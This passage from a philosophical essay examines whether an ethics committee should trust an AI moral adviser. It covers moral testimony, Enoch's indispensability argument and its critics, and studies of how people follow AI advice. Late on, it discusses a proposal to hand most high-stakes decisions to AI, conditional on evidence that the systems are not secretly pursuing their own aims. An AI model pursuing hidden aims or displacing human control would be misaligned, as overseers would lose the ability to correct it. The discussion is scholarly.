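This rule is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing the output against other reasons. If no exception applies, the committee adopts the verdict, whatever its members thought. The rule may still be the sensible one for busy people. Lange also argues that the rule keeps experts in practice and gives them a reason to supervise the machine, because someone has to notice when an exception applies.

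In the hospital case, a nurse might have heard the patient say he would rather not know, and the committee might have forgotten to tell the adviser. The exception for unconsidered reasons handles this well. The validation requirement is more problematic. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, and his best candidates are narrow tools for reading medical images, which clinicians can validate by checking which patients had tumours. It is hard to say what the committee could learn later that would show whether this patient should have been told.

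### Taking a moral claim on trust

Perhaps even validating an adviser would not be enough, because moral claims are not the kind of thing one should believe on someone else's word. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, gave an example in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A man knows all the facts about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes her, gives it up, and tells anyone who asks that his wife said it was wrong. This pure moral deference seems odd, though it would not seem odd for him to turn left on her word because she has a better sense of direction.

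The oddness of moral deference is easy to exaggerate. A student who believes a historian about which Nazi was the worst is deferring on the facts about what each of them did. Someone in a quarrel may sensibly ask a passing stranger which of them is being unfair, because the stranger has no stake in it. McGrath herself holds that moral deference can give people justified belief, and even knowledge, just as deference to physicists can. If moral questions have correct answers, and some people are better placed to find them, it is hard to see why their testimony would not be evidence.

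Alison Hills is the best-known critic of moral deference, but she accepts most of this. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that some moral knowledge is plainly knowledge of facts, such as that one should be kind and not patronising. She is replying to the suggestion that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, and so cannot be passed on by word of mouth. She also discusses Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks that when women he knows call a man sexist and he cannot see why, he should take their word for it. Hills reports wide agreement that people with good reason to distrust their own judgement may defer in this way.

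According to Hills, deference fails to provide moral understanding. Someone who understands why the patient must be told can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons, and give the reasons when told the conclusion. She can also do both in similar cases, such as when the next patient has early dementia or no family. Nobody gets these abilities just from hearing "tell him". Hills thinks they matter partly because they lead to true judgements in new cases, and partly because an action has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but his act lacks moral worth.

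If the committee merely obeys its adviser, its members may be less admirable than they could have been. Relying on advisers might also make them worse at moral reasoning, a risk that Landes, Voinea and Uszkai consider in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024). Neither point gives the members any reason to doubt the adviser's verdict. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, grants that testimony provides at best knowledge without understanding, but points out that this makes testimony less than ideal, not bad.

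Hills answers that understanding is an epistemic aim as well as a moral one, so it can be rational to pursue understanding and forgo available knowledge. That seems right about how to conduct an inquiry. Someone who enjoys chess problems may reasonably refuse to look at the solution. But if she catches sight of it, she has a reason to think the knight goes to f7. The committee is in the same position, since it has already asked for the verdict and read it.

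Fileva distinguishes two easily confused kinds of pessimism about moral testimony. Moral pessimists hold that people can get justified beliefs from moral testimony but ought not to form them that way. Fileva compares an academic who reviews a manuscript and simply adopts the opinion of a better-qualified reviewer. The opinion is probably correct, but the academic has still failed to do the job. Epistemic pessimists hold that testimony does not justify moral beliefs at all, because there are no moral experts or because we cannot tell who they are. Fileva finds moral pessimism more plausible but rejects Hills's version of it, since we happily rely on our own moral intuitions when we cannot explain them.

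Moral pessimism applies to AI advisers at least as much as to human ones. It gives the committee a reason to ask for arguments as well as verdicts, and to think those arguments through. If the members understand for themselves why the patient must be told, they no longer believe it on the adviser's word. But an ethics committee has unusually strong reasons to get the answer right, because its decisions affect someone else. Fileva cites Enoch's view that when the stakes are high, such reasons can outweigh whatever is wrong with deferring.

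McGrath now gives a moral explanation of the oddness. In the abstract of her talk *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) argues that someone who purely defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and she tests this explanation on cases involving artificial moral advisers. She contrasts it with Paulina Sliwa's view that the oddness comes from badly chosen examples, and with Timothy Williamson's view that it reflects a parochial fondness for autonomy. On any of these explanations, the oddness of believing an adviser is not evidence that what it says is false.

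### Does moral advice need a person behind it?

Robert Sparrow (2021) thinks machines are the wrong kind of thing to give moral advice, however accurate they are. *Why machines cannot be moral* describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another decade in worse health. Adam consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists with astounding accuracy, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects us to find this foolish, although we don't think it foolish to use an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage.

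He explains that an ethical dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Adam can't hand it over, and if he later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision and not the app's. Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends on the life and character of the person who gives it. A remark that is profound when a wise person makes it can be "banal when printed on a tea towel". A machine has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice that could help us tell wisdom from glibness. Sparrow concludes that a machine can advise us only as a book can. He also denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. If he is right, the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 make no sense.

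Sparrow is right about responsibility, but responsibility does not determine what Adam should believe. A surgeon who operates because of a laboratory result is responsible for operating, and the result may still justify her belief that there is a tumour. Sparrow also insists that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that approving of an answer does not make it correct. If so, any adviser that answers a hundred moral questions gets some number of them right. We may be unable to find out how many, but that is a different objection from the one about lives and faces.

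A nurse who has looked after many people who died without being told has the kind of authority Sparrow has in mind. The natural explanation is that her experience helps her see what matters. If so, her life is evidence that her advice is good, and other evidence could support advice from another source. Sparrow would object that the content of such advice is inseparable from the person giving it. This is plausible for much of what Adam needs, such as help in facing what he is about to do, but less plausible for the question of whether he should do it. If the nurse's advice reached the committee in an unsigned letter, the members would have less reason to trust it, but it would be no less correct.

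Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make a later argument that depends less on this picture of ethics. They start from Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. They argue that machines can't be responsible for anything, so their outputs are not testimony and give us no reason to believe anything unless a human vouches for them. But they also discuss Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" when it sees something red. The parrot isn't testifying, but anyone who knows its record can infer that something red is nearby. They allow that a person who has watched a machine over time can form beliefs from its outputs in the same way, provided she takes responsibility for them.

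This is consistent with the reliability view. Its defenders would have to treat the adviser as an instrument rather than a witness, but the probabilities would stay the same. However, the parrot's owner knows its record because he can see red things for himself.

### How could the committee check?

This returns to the epistemic kind of pessimism, which Fileva traces to McGrath's earlier work. McGrath sees no objection in principle to moral deference, but told Pierson and Gibert that identifying moral experts poses special difficulties. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can check a forecaster's record against the weather, but the committee can check a moral adviser's record only against its own moral judgements, which is the difficulty Frank and Klincewicz noted.

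Hills replies that we only need someone who is right about the question at hand, not an expert who is right about everything, and that it may not be so hard to find a person with the right experience and good judgement. She adds that general doubts about moral judgement apply to our own judgements too. This is a fair answer for human advisers, because we have seen how our friends treat people and remember when they noticed something we had missed. It helps less with a machine that has only answered questions.

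The committee might begin with fifty cases in which every member is sure of the answer. If the adviser gets them all right, that would rule out a crude failure. But it would do little to show whether the adviser is good at hard cases, because we should expect the same result from one that has learned what people agree about and guesses everywhere else. Tests of actual models face the same difficulty.

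Cases where the adviser disagreed with the committee provide better evidence. Perhaps the members examined its reasons, changed their minds, and stayed convinced after arguing with colleagues who had never seen its advice. A system that only guessed on difficult questions would be unlikely to produce such a record, though a merely persuasive one might. The committee can also test the adviser in a way it couldn't test a chaplain, by putting the same case to it a hundred times with small changes. A verdict that changes with the patient's surname would reveal a fault, but an adviser whose verdicts change only for good reasons may still be consistently mistaken.

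Without evidence of this kind, the committee should treat the adviser as no better placed than itself. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion of moral deference as suspicion of deferring to an equal, which is suspect in any subject. McGrath makes a similar observation about two equally competent mathematicians. If the committee's judgement and the adviser's had the same ratio but supported opposite conclusions, they would cancel out and leave the credence where it started. The disagreement would then give the committee a reason for doubt, but not a reason to adopt the adviser's view.

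The committee may not even know that much. Suppose it thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or to guess on hard questions, where a good adviser says "Tell him" with probability 0.8 if that is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The overall probability of hearing "Tell him" is then 0.65 if it is right and 0.35 if it is wrong, so a committee that started with a credence of 0.5 ends at 0.65. If the committee instead thinks the adviser is as likely to be systematically wrong as systematically right, perhaps because the family typed the question and the system tends to give users the answer they want, the two possibilities cancel out and its credence stays at 0.5.

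An adviser can change what the committee does even if the committee only half trusts it. A committee that started at a probability of 0.1 and thought its adviser equally likely to be good or guessing would end at about 0.17, just above the one-in-six threshold for telling the patient. It would then be right to tell him because of the advice, even though it thinks the advice is almost five times as likely to be wrong as right.

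## Whether being needed for deliberation is evidence of truth

That calculation does not treat the committee's need for an answer as evidence. Enoch's argument suggests that this may be too strict. He thinks need ultimately supports some of our most respectable ways of forming beliefs, including those scientists use to explain the world. If so, perhaps it can also support what we take for granted when we decide what to do. His critics have looked for a difference between explaining and deciding that would undermine this inference.

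### Why trust the best explanation?

A doctor sees a shadow on a scan and abnormal cells in a biopsy, and concludes that the patient has cancer because nothing else explains both findings as well. This is inference to the best explanation, and Harman's challenge to moral facts depends on it. If asked why she trusts this method, the doctor may point to its long record of success. But to conclude from that record that the method tends to find the truth, she has to suppose that this tendency best explains the record, so she is using the method to defend itself.

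Enoch and Schechter took up this problem in *How are basic belief-forming methods justified?* (2008). A DNA test justifies a belief about who a child's father is only if we already have evidence that such tests are accurate. Inference to the best explanation is basic and doesn't rest on evidence of this kind. On their account, we may use it because it is our only chance of succeeding in a project we cannot rationally give up.

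The case for treating deliberation in the same way is then:

- We are justified in using inference to the best explanation, although we cannot defend it without going in a circle.
- We are justified because we need it to explain the world, and we cannot rationally give up trying to explain the world.
- We cannot rationally give up deliberating either, and deliberating commits us to normative truths.
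- So we have the same kind of justification for believing in normative truths.

Harman's followers themselves rely on inference to the best explanation, so they can hardly deny the opening premise. They need either a different account of why that method is justified or a reason why Enoch's account does not extend to deliberation.

McPherson and Plunkett reject Enoch's account in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, but they grant that it promises to explain why the rules of evidence have authority over us. Someone who doesn't care about evidence seems to be making a mistake, whereas someone who doesn't care about the rules of chess may just dislike chess. On Enoch's account, the difference is that we ought to engage in the projects that the rules of evidence serve. As Kelley notes, Enoch accepts that positive evidence of unreliability can defeat the justification.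 So even on his view, the hospital committee could not answer the adviser's bad record by citing its need for an adviser.

### The connection with truth

McPherson and Plunkett think that Enoch has described the wrong kind of justification. They imagine Hallie, who believes that when she sings in the shower she sounds exactly like Steve Perry of the rock band Journey. Her friends have told her that she doesn't, and she could find out by listening. A demon now threatens to torture every sentient being if she stops believing it. She has an overwhelming practical reason to keep her belief, but she has no more evidence for it than before. Their argument against Enoch is:

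- An adequate explanation of why a basic method gives epistemic justification must appeal to some positive connection between the method and the truth of the resulting beliefs.
- Enoch's explanation appeals only to our need for the method in a project that we cannot rationally give up, and this is not such a connection.
- So Enoch has not explained how the method gives epistemic justification.

The opening premise, Truth-Directedness, requires that a method's connection with truth help explain why the method justifies belief, not just that the connection exist. Suppose someone claimed that a method is basic because God commands us to use it, and God in fact commands only reliable methods. The methods would be connected with truth, but that connection wouldn't help explain why they justify belief. For the same reason, it doesn't help Enoch to add that evolution has made our moral judgements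 roughly accurate.

One of their counterexamples to Enoch's account is Sparky, an AI system with genuine beliefs and the same powers of memory and reasoning as Sally, an ordinary woman. Researchers have connected Sparky to Sally all her life, so it receives the same sensory evidence. It accepts the same ethical claims for the same reasons, but it cannot deliberate about what to do. Enoch's account implies that Sally therefore has some justification for believing in ethical facts that Sparky lacks, which is very hard to accept. If the hospital's adviser were like Sparky, it could follow every argument the committee considered and, on Enoch's account, still have less reason than the committee to believe in ethical facts, simply because it never has to decide anything.

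In another example, Marjorie has strong evidence that scientists are preventing her decisions from affecting what she does. If that were true, she would have little reason to deliberate. By Enoch's test, she therefore has some justification for believing that her decisions do have effects, and she can weigh it against the evidence. But it seems implausible that she could gain this justification without examining her nervous system.

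Enoch's best reply is to ask what connects inference to the best explanation with truth. McPherson and Plunkett are confident that someone could describe the connection, but they leave that to others. Reliability is an obvious candidate, but it leads to a well-known problem. If a demon deceived someone with exactly your experiences and memories about almost everything, she would seem as reasonable as you are, although her methods would mostly give her false beliefs. Kelley reports that Lutz rejects Truth-Directedness, arguing that any account that satisfies it will face this problem.

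However, the requirement allows for other connections. Perhaps it matters only whether a person pursues the truth responsibly, as the deceived woman does. Enoch could then defend inference to the best explanation as the only way we have of pursuing the truth. To defend the commitments of deliberation in the same way, he would have to say that they justify belief because deliberation pursues truth. But he says only that we cannot rationally give up deliberation, and that could also be true of a project that doesn't aim at truth. McPherson and Plunkett mention Cuneo's example of a good opinion of oneself, which people may need but which is not evidence of their merits. Their objection therefore seems to succeed against Enoch's principle as he states it, although they still need to give an account of explanation.

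McPherson and Plunkett also consider some fallback positions. A defender might apply the argument only to truths about what we ought to believe, and then claim that moral truths are no more mysterious. But when we wonder what to believe about the weather, we usually think about the weather, not about what we ought to believe, so it is less clear that such thinking commits us to normative truths. A defender might instead claim that a certain kind of deliberation makes ethical claims true. That would connect deliberation with ethical truth, but it is a form of constructivism, on which ethical facts depend on us, and Enoch denies that they do. A defender could also say that need gives us only an ethical reason for belief, but then we might find that we ought, ethically, to believe something for which we have no evidence.

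### Worsnip and the missing method

Worsnip is willing to assume that need can justify a basic method. He objects that this wouldn't get Enoch from explanation to deliberation, because need enters the case for electrons twice. We need inference to the best explanation in order to explain things, and our explanations need the entities they mention. Only the second kind of need has a counterpart in Enoch's argument:

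- Our need for electrons in explanations justifies belief in them because we are justified in using a method that takes us from that need to their existence.
- We are justified in using that method because explaining things involves using it.
- Deliberating about what to do does not involve any method that takes us from the needs of deliberation to the existence of what it needs.
- So the justification for believing in electrons does not carry over to normative truths.

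Worsnip calls the missing method "inference to a presupposition of deliberation". In the hospital, the committee members argue about the patient's unfinished affairs and his family's distress. None of them argues that there must be normative truths because they could not be having this discussion otherwise. Someone might argue that way in a philosophy seminar, but people can be perfectly rational without ever taking part in one.

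Enoch suggested to Worsnip that the relevant method might be normative reasoning, which deliberation plainly involves. Both agreed that this would be a major change to the argument. Normative reasoning takes the committee from facts about the patient to a conclusion such as "he must be told", but not to the conclusion that there are irreducibly normative truths. Worsnip points out that, if Enoch's principle is correct, the revised argument might still show that our ordinary normative beliefs are justified in general. That would be interesting, but many of Enoch's opponents already believe it.

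Kelley replies that Worsnip sets the standard for indispensability too high. A deliberator may be able to carry on without believing in normative truths, since people can do things they have little reason to do. On Kelley's view, the belief is still indispensable if giving it up would undermine her reason for deliberating. But this shows at most that she needs the belief, whereas Worsnip denies that she needs the inference. She could hold the belief without inferring it, for example because she grew up with it. A more promising reply is that the method may be the trust people generally place in what their activities presuppose, rather than an inference. Worsnip would then have to explain why this trust is not part of deliberating. This reply makes deliberation look less like explanation than Enoch claimed, but it may be enough for his argument.

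### Could deliberation need something that doesn't exist?

Cline's objection concerns existence and does not depend on any theory of basic methods:

- If something is part of the actual explanation of an event, it exists.
- Something could be indispensable to deliberation and not exist.
- So discovering what deliberation needs does not settle what exists, as discovering an actual explanation does.

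Cline's example is libertarian free will, the power to choose differently even if everything before the choice had been the same. Perhaps the chair of the committee cannot weigh telling the patient against keeping quiet unless she assumes that both options are open to her in this sense. She may still lack that power. To find out, we would have to investigate what causes people's choices, which is a matter of explanation. Cline concludes that deliberation is not an independent guide to what exists.

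The comparison is unfair because it compares successful explanations with presuppositions that may be mistaken. Explanations can be mistaken too. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and this was the best explanation available to many of them, but phlogiston does not exist. And if the committee does discover a reason to tell the patient, that reason exists. Enoch claims only that needing a belief for deliberation gives us a justification for it that further evidence could defeat, and he can say the same about belief in free will.

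But the history of phlogiston also supports Cline. Chemists discovered their mistake by weighing substances before and after burning them. If there were no irreducibly normative truths, a committee could still reach its decision as usual, and nothing in its deliberation would reveal the mistake. Explanations are open to correction in a way that the presuppositions of deliberation don't seem to be. This gives us a good reason to trust need less as evidence in deliberation than in science, though it doesn't prove that need is no evidence at all.

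### The comparison with mathematics

Mary Leng and Alan Baker assess Enoch's argument by comparing it with the argument about numbers. Paseau and Baker, in *Indispensability*, find it striking that the argument about numbers justifies mathematics on grounds from outside mathematics.

Leng doubts that Enoch's argument has this advantage. According to Faraci (2018), in *Explanation in Ethics and Mathematics*, she worries about its explicitly normative premises. The worry could be put as one of circularity, since calling deliberation rationally non-optional is already a normative claim. The argument about numbers also includes a claim about what we ought to believe, but someone who doubts that there are numbers can accept that claim without first accepting that numbers exist.

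Faraci thinks Enoch answers Leng successfully, and there is certainly a good answer available. Naturalists and many other opponents of robust realism agree that we ought to deliberate, and disagree with Enoch only about what makes this true. He can therefore use the premise that we ought to deliberate against them without begging the question. Dropping the premise would also weaken his argument. McPherson and Plunkett observe that his 2007 version did not rest on an explicitly normative account of which projects are indispensable. But we can imagine creatures designed to be unable to stop doing something worthless, and it is hard to see how needing a belief for that activity could justify the belief. Leng's worry remains serious for people who deny that there are any normative truths, and Kelley notes that Enoch's argument most directly opposes their view.

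The argument also fails against more limited forms of scepticism, as Enoch acknowledges. Someone might believe that there are truths about how to achieve one's aims but that every moral claim is false. She could deliberate about what to do without presupposing that a patient has a moral right to the truth. So even if Enoch is right, he has not shown that moral claims such as "the patient must be told" are ever true.

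Baker (2016), in *Non-Optional Projects*, draws a comparison with mathematics that is more favourable to Enoch. Baker asks what follows if we give up Quine's holism, which let evidence for a theory count for its mathematics too. We must then ask whether each scientific project needs mathematics and whether we could rationally give up the project. For instance, biologists have proposed an explanation of why some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years that relies on 13 and 17 being prime, but it isn't obviously irrational to take no interest in cicadas. By contrast, it is plausible that every instance of practical deliberation involves something normative. Baker concludes that within Enoch's framework, giving up holism weakens the argument in mathematics but not in ethics.

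Enoch welcomes this result in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics: Even Better than in Mathematics?* and maintains that his own argument is more secure than the mathematical one in some respects. But he recognises that "easy-road" nominalism may have several counterparts in ethics. Nominalists deny that there are numbers. Field took the hard road of trying to do science without them, whereas an easy-road nominalist accepts that science needs mathematics but denies that this commits us to numbers. Someone could likewise agree that every deliberation needs normative claims, but hold that people only have to accept these claims for the purpose of deciding. Even if normative claims are more widespread in deliberation than numbers are in science, this does not show that deliberation requires us to believe them.

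### Kelley's repair

Kelley agrees with McPherson and Plunkett that justification must be connected to truth, and tries to establish that connection through the role of deliberation in inquiry. Suppose you want to find out where you can buy lion's mane mushrooms near your home. You decide to look at the farmers' market, choose between driving and walking, and find a way round an accident blocking the road. You deliberate about these actions in order to discover something. Even a chess player staring at the ceiling has to decide which moves to think about. Kelley concludes that deliberation is part of what makes creatures like us successful inquirers.

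Enoch's principle covered any project that we cannot rationally give up. Kelley restricts it to projects that are part of being a successful inquirer, meaning one who reaches the truth often enough. This excludes sleep, which makes inquiry possible but is not part of it. Deliberation qualifies because it is part of a common and important kind of inquiry that would probably fail without it, though many easy inquiries require no deliberation. If deliberation requires belief in irreducibly normative truths, then so does successful inquiry, and the belief is epistemically justified.

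Enoch and Schechter briefly considered a restriction of this kind in 2008. They saw that it would help answer the charge of confusing practical with epistemic justification, but they rejected it because they thought the restricted account would explain less and leave out some justified methods, and because they doubted that anyone could isolate a purely epistemic set of goals. Kelley focuses on the worry about omitted methods. Enoch and Schechter's example was reliance on normative intuitions, which they took to be necessary for deliberation but not for any epistemic project. The example fails if deliberation is itself part of inquiry.

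Kelley's version technically satisfies Truth-Directedness, since it explains justification by success in finding the truth. But Kelley sees that the connection with truth could be of the wrong sort, since an account that counted only unreliable methods as basic would also mention truth. Kelley therefore requires the connection to give us some reason to think that the method is reliable, and argues that it does. If a method that inquiry depends on were unreliable, we would usually notice and stop trusting it, and there would be few successful inquirers. But there are many successful inquirers, so the methods are probably reliable.

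This is convincing for perception, because if your eyes regularly misled you, you would keep arriving at the wrong market. It is much less convincing for belief in irreducibly normative truths. If there were no such truths, you would find the mushrooms just as quickly, and nothing about the trip would reveal the mistake. The false belief would still help us inquire successfully into other questions, but not into whether it was true. Kelley allows that the argument may not hold where we could not discover that a method was unreliable, and this looks like such a case.

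For similar reasons, the repair does not fully answer McPherson and Plunkett's examples. Kelley says the examples stop being persuasive once we appreciate how much inquiry depends on deliberation. Sally has to decide where to look, while Sparky receives the results without deciding anything. But they end up with the same evidence and reason about it in the same way, so it is still odd to say that Sally has an extra justification for believing in ethical facts.

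Worsnip's objection is as strong as it was against Enoch, because he can point out that nobody finds mushrooms by inferring the presuppositions of deliberation. Kelley mentions Cline's objection but doesn't answer it, and it seems to apply directly. If deliberation requires libertarian free will and inquiry requires deliberation, then by the same reasoning we have some epistemic justification for believing in libertarian free will, even though a shopper without it would do equally well. Leng's worry is somewhat less pressing, because Kelley can describe which projects make people successful inquirers without using the word "ought". But the test of what those projects need still refers to our reasons for engaging in them.

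Baker's point that deliberation always involves something normative also applies to deliberation within inquiry, but inquiry may need only a very narrow range of normative truths. Kelley argues that discovering that driving is the best way to the market is different from concluding that you ought to drive there. If so, the shopper needs a truth such as "one ought to take the best known means to one's end", but not any truth about what doctors owe to the dying. Kelley accepts that the argument may support only certain kinds of normative fact, and says that justification for particular ethical beliefs should come from something like normative reflection.

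### Deciding by morning

Suppose the hospital will discharge the patient at nine tomorrow, and the adviser recommends telling him. Two committee members believe the verdict, for different reasons.

One of them thinks that doctors stopped concealing cancer diagnoses partly because they came to see that patients must be told. Harman would prefer an explanation without the moral fact, and he may be right. But her belief rests on the right kind of reason, because she thinks the change would have been less likely if concealment had been permissible. She should become less confident if she finds a better explanation.

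The other member believes the verdict because the committee must decide by morning and has no one else to ask. At midnight the ward calls to say that the patient will stay until Friday. The committee no longer needs an answer that night, but it has learned nothing about whether the patient must be told. If the member became less confident in the verdict after the call, or more confident when someone moved the discharge forward, he would be confused. McPherson and Plunkett describe a similar case in which a demon temporarily removes a man's capacity to deliberate without his noticing. They find it very odd to suppose that this could reduce his justification for believing in ethical facts.

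Enoch would not endorse the second member's reasoning, because trusting an AI adviser is not a basic method. It is more like trusting a DNA test. Enoch and his critics agree that such methods require prior evidence of accuracy, so the committee can ask for that evidence without first settling the dispute about basic methods.

The demand for a connection with truth applies more strongly to the adviser than to the committee's own deliberation. The members have to rely on their own reasoning even when they assess the adviser, so it is plausible that they may trust that reasoning to some extent without independent support. They have less excuse for trusting the adviser by default, because they can use their own reasoning to examine it. Constructivism would not remove this difference, because if the committee's deliberation helped to make it true that the patient must be told, the adviser's verdict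 would at best be a forecast of what the members would conclude.

Cline's objection also becomes stronger. Two hospitals could depend equally on their advisers and have patients whose situations are alike in every relevant respect, yet one adviser could recommend disclosure and the other silence. If needing a verdict were evidence of its truth, each hospital would have equally good evidence for its own verdict, although at most one verdict is right. Two committees that reasoned for themselves could disagree in the same way, but Enoch's conclusion would survive because it is only that there are normative truths, which both committees presuppose. The argument about advisers is more vulnerable to such disagreement because it was supposed to support a particular verdict.

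Baker's comparison does not help the case for the adviser either. Every deliberation seems to involve normative claims, but an adviser could be necessary for only some. In that respect the adviser resembles mathematics without holism, and its defenders would have to show, case by case, that the committee could not rationally give up the deliberation in question. Leng's worry makes little difference here, because a committee trying to do the right thing already accepts that it ought to deliberate.

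Worsnip's objection is weaker when applied to AI advisers. He found no method in ordinary deliberation that leads from a need for normative truths to their existence. But "ask the adviser and believe what it says" is a method, and it leads directly to conclusions such as "the patient must be told". If people could not deliberate without it, it would be as much a part of deliberating as inference to the best explanation is of explaining. The argument for believing advisers would then avoid the gap Worsnip found in Enoch's argument, but it would still depend on the claim that needing a method can justify trusting it, which McPherson and Plunkett reject.

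Kelley's version would not help people who left all their deliberation to advisers. Kelley considers someone who could hand over all the deliberation in her inquiries to another person, and says that inquiry would require different things of her than of us. A committee that let a machine do all its deliberating would be in the same position, so it could no longer claim, on Kelley's grounds, that it had to deliberate to succeed as an inquirer.

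## Whether AI advisers are needed, and what that would show

So far, the committee's need for its adviser has been an assumption. Premise 1 of the argument about AI advisers is that we cannot carry out some project without relying on their normative judgements. But a committee can need an adviser for several things, most of which are irrelevant to that premise.

### Facts, arguments and verdicts

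Suppose the hospital's adviser returns a page of advice in three parts. The first is a report that most patients with this cancer guess their diagnosis within two months. The second is a reminder that last spring the committee told a woman her diagnosis against her husband's wishes, followed by the question of what makes this man's case different. The third is the verdict that he must be told.

A committee that needs only the report about patients trusts the adviser on a matter of fact, as it trusts the pathology laboratory, and its members decide for themselves how much the fact matters. A committee that needs the comparison with last spring's case needs an argument. The members might never have thought of the comparison, but once they have it they can judge whether the cases are really alike, just as a student may need a teacher to find a proof but not to check it. In both cases the members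 reach the normative judgement themselves, so premise 1 is true only of a committee that needs the adviser's verdict.

Members who need an adviser's arguments can come to need its verdict instead. The adviser might compare the case with ten thousand others and weigh forty considerations against each other, and no member could follow the argument. The members would then have to take the conclusion on trust or go without it.

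We could find out what a committee needs by deleting the last line of the advice and seeing whether the members can still decide. This committee surely could, because ethics committees settled such cases before they had AI advisers, and a committee with a good survey and an apt comparison would be better placed than they were.

### What people take from AI advice

In the last of three studies, Landes and colleagues ran the opposite test by keeping the verdict and removing the reasons. All three studies used British participants and everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds it would sell online for $300.

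In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by advice that favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference to these answers, although participants rated the philosopher more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

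In the next study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried out a system called AdviceAI by asking it two questions of their own. The system gave either sensible or absurd replies. The absurd version told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version about 71 points lower. They then saw AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and the system's earlier performance had no detectable effect on how far they followed its advice.

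In the last study, 663 people received advice to choose the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. A bare recommendation, lengthened with a restatement of the dilemma, moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. The reported averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons. That difference was not statistically significant, though good reasons may have had a small extra effect that the study could not detect. Ridiculous reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option, but Landes and colleagues advise caution about this result because they had not predicted it.

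Landes and colleagues conclude that people tend to follow a recommendation unless something in it looks wrong. The verdict itself seems to have been the main influence, since the bare recommendation contained no new facts or arguments. But people did not need it, since every participant in the last two studies had answered the dilemma before seeing any advice about it, and those in the last study largely reported that the advice had not affected their answers. Widespread use of AI advisers would therefore not show that anyone needs them. Landes and colleagues suggest that people may defer more readily in medical ethics, where the details are complex and the outcomes uncertain. They did not test this, and people who defer readily may still be able to decide for themselves.

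### The case for handing decisions over

The best argument that people need AI advisers concerns systems much more capable than today's. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions instead of people. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay.

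He gives three reasons. First, humans have limited virtue because they evolved through a process without moral aims, whereas developers build AI systems with moral aims in mind and could make them far more compassionate and scrupulous. Second, a world with superintelligent machines would raise very difficult problems, such as how to divide the resources of space. Third, some threats may develop faster than any person can respond. Before a handover, he would want strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing aims of their own. He would also want them to be highly intelligent, good at philosophy, stable in their preferences but willing to revise their values for good reasons, and successful in lower-stakes work such as running a company.

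Not all of this supports a need for verdicts. He presents the intellectual problems as decisions that "depend on being right on non-moral matters", so they mainly show a need for facts. The need for speed can require people to delegate a decision without requiring them to believe anything. If a system has to block an attack within a second, nobody has time to form a view about whether it should, and anyone who reads the record later has time to think that question through.

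People more plausibly need an AI's verdict on a moral question when they have failed to answer it themselves and a great deal depends on it. One example is how to compare possible future populations. Totalism ranks them by total welfare, so it recommends creating vast numbers of lives barely worth living if that would maximise the total. On critical-level theories, an extra happy life makes things better only if its welfare exceeds a certain level, so the same future might be bad. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and people may one day have to act on an answer. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future guided by no particular values would have less than a tenth of that. If he is even roughly right, people might need a machine's verdict and not just its help.

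He argues that the systems would make better decisions, not that their verdicts would be true because people need them. In the comments that Forethought published with the essay, a reader asked him how we know that AI is capable of moral reasoning. He replied that his claim was conditional, and that we should hand over decisions if we have guarantees that it is. People could then believe the verdicts because of those guarantees, and needing the verdicts would give them no further reason to believe them.

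His plan for a world without moral facts shows most clearly that people can need AI advisers without the advisers' judgements being true. Under this plan, the systems should decide as if in a parliament where each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. People might need these decisions just as much, but there would be no moral truths for them to match.

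Bentham's Bulldog also considers letting people consult AI systems but still make the decisions themselves. He accepts this as a temporary arrangement, but thinks human control would eventually make things worse, like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He expects people to ignore unwelcome advice, for instance about the suffering of wild animals.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports some evidence of such resistance from four studies with 2,604 British participants in all. In the first two, with 1,008 and 1,030 people, each participant saw advice from either human or AI advisers. One case was about whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it in a cellar. Participants trusted the AI advisers less even when the advice was the same, though the effects were modest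 (β = 0.12 and 0.29, in studies large enough to detect effects of about 0.3). Participants were also less willing to rely on the AI advisers in future, and blamed people more for following them. Even when they agreed with an AI adviser, they expected to agree with it less in future than with a human who had given the same advice.

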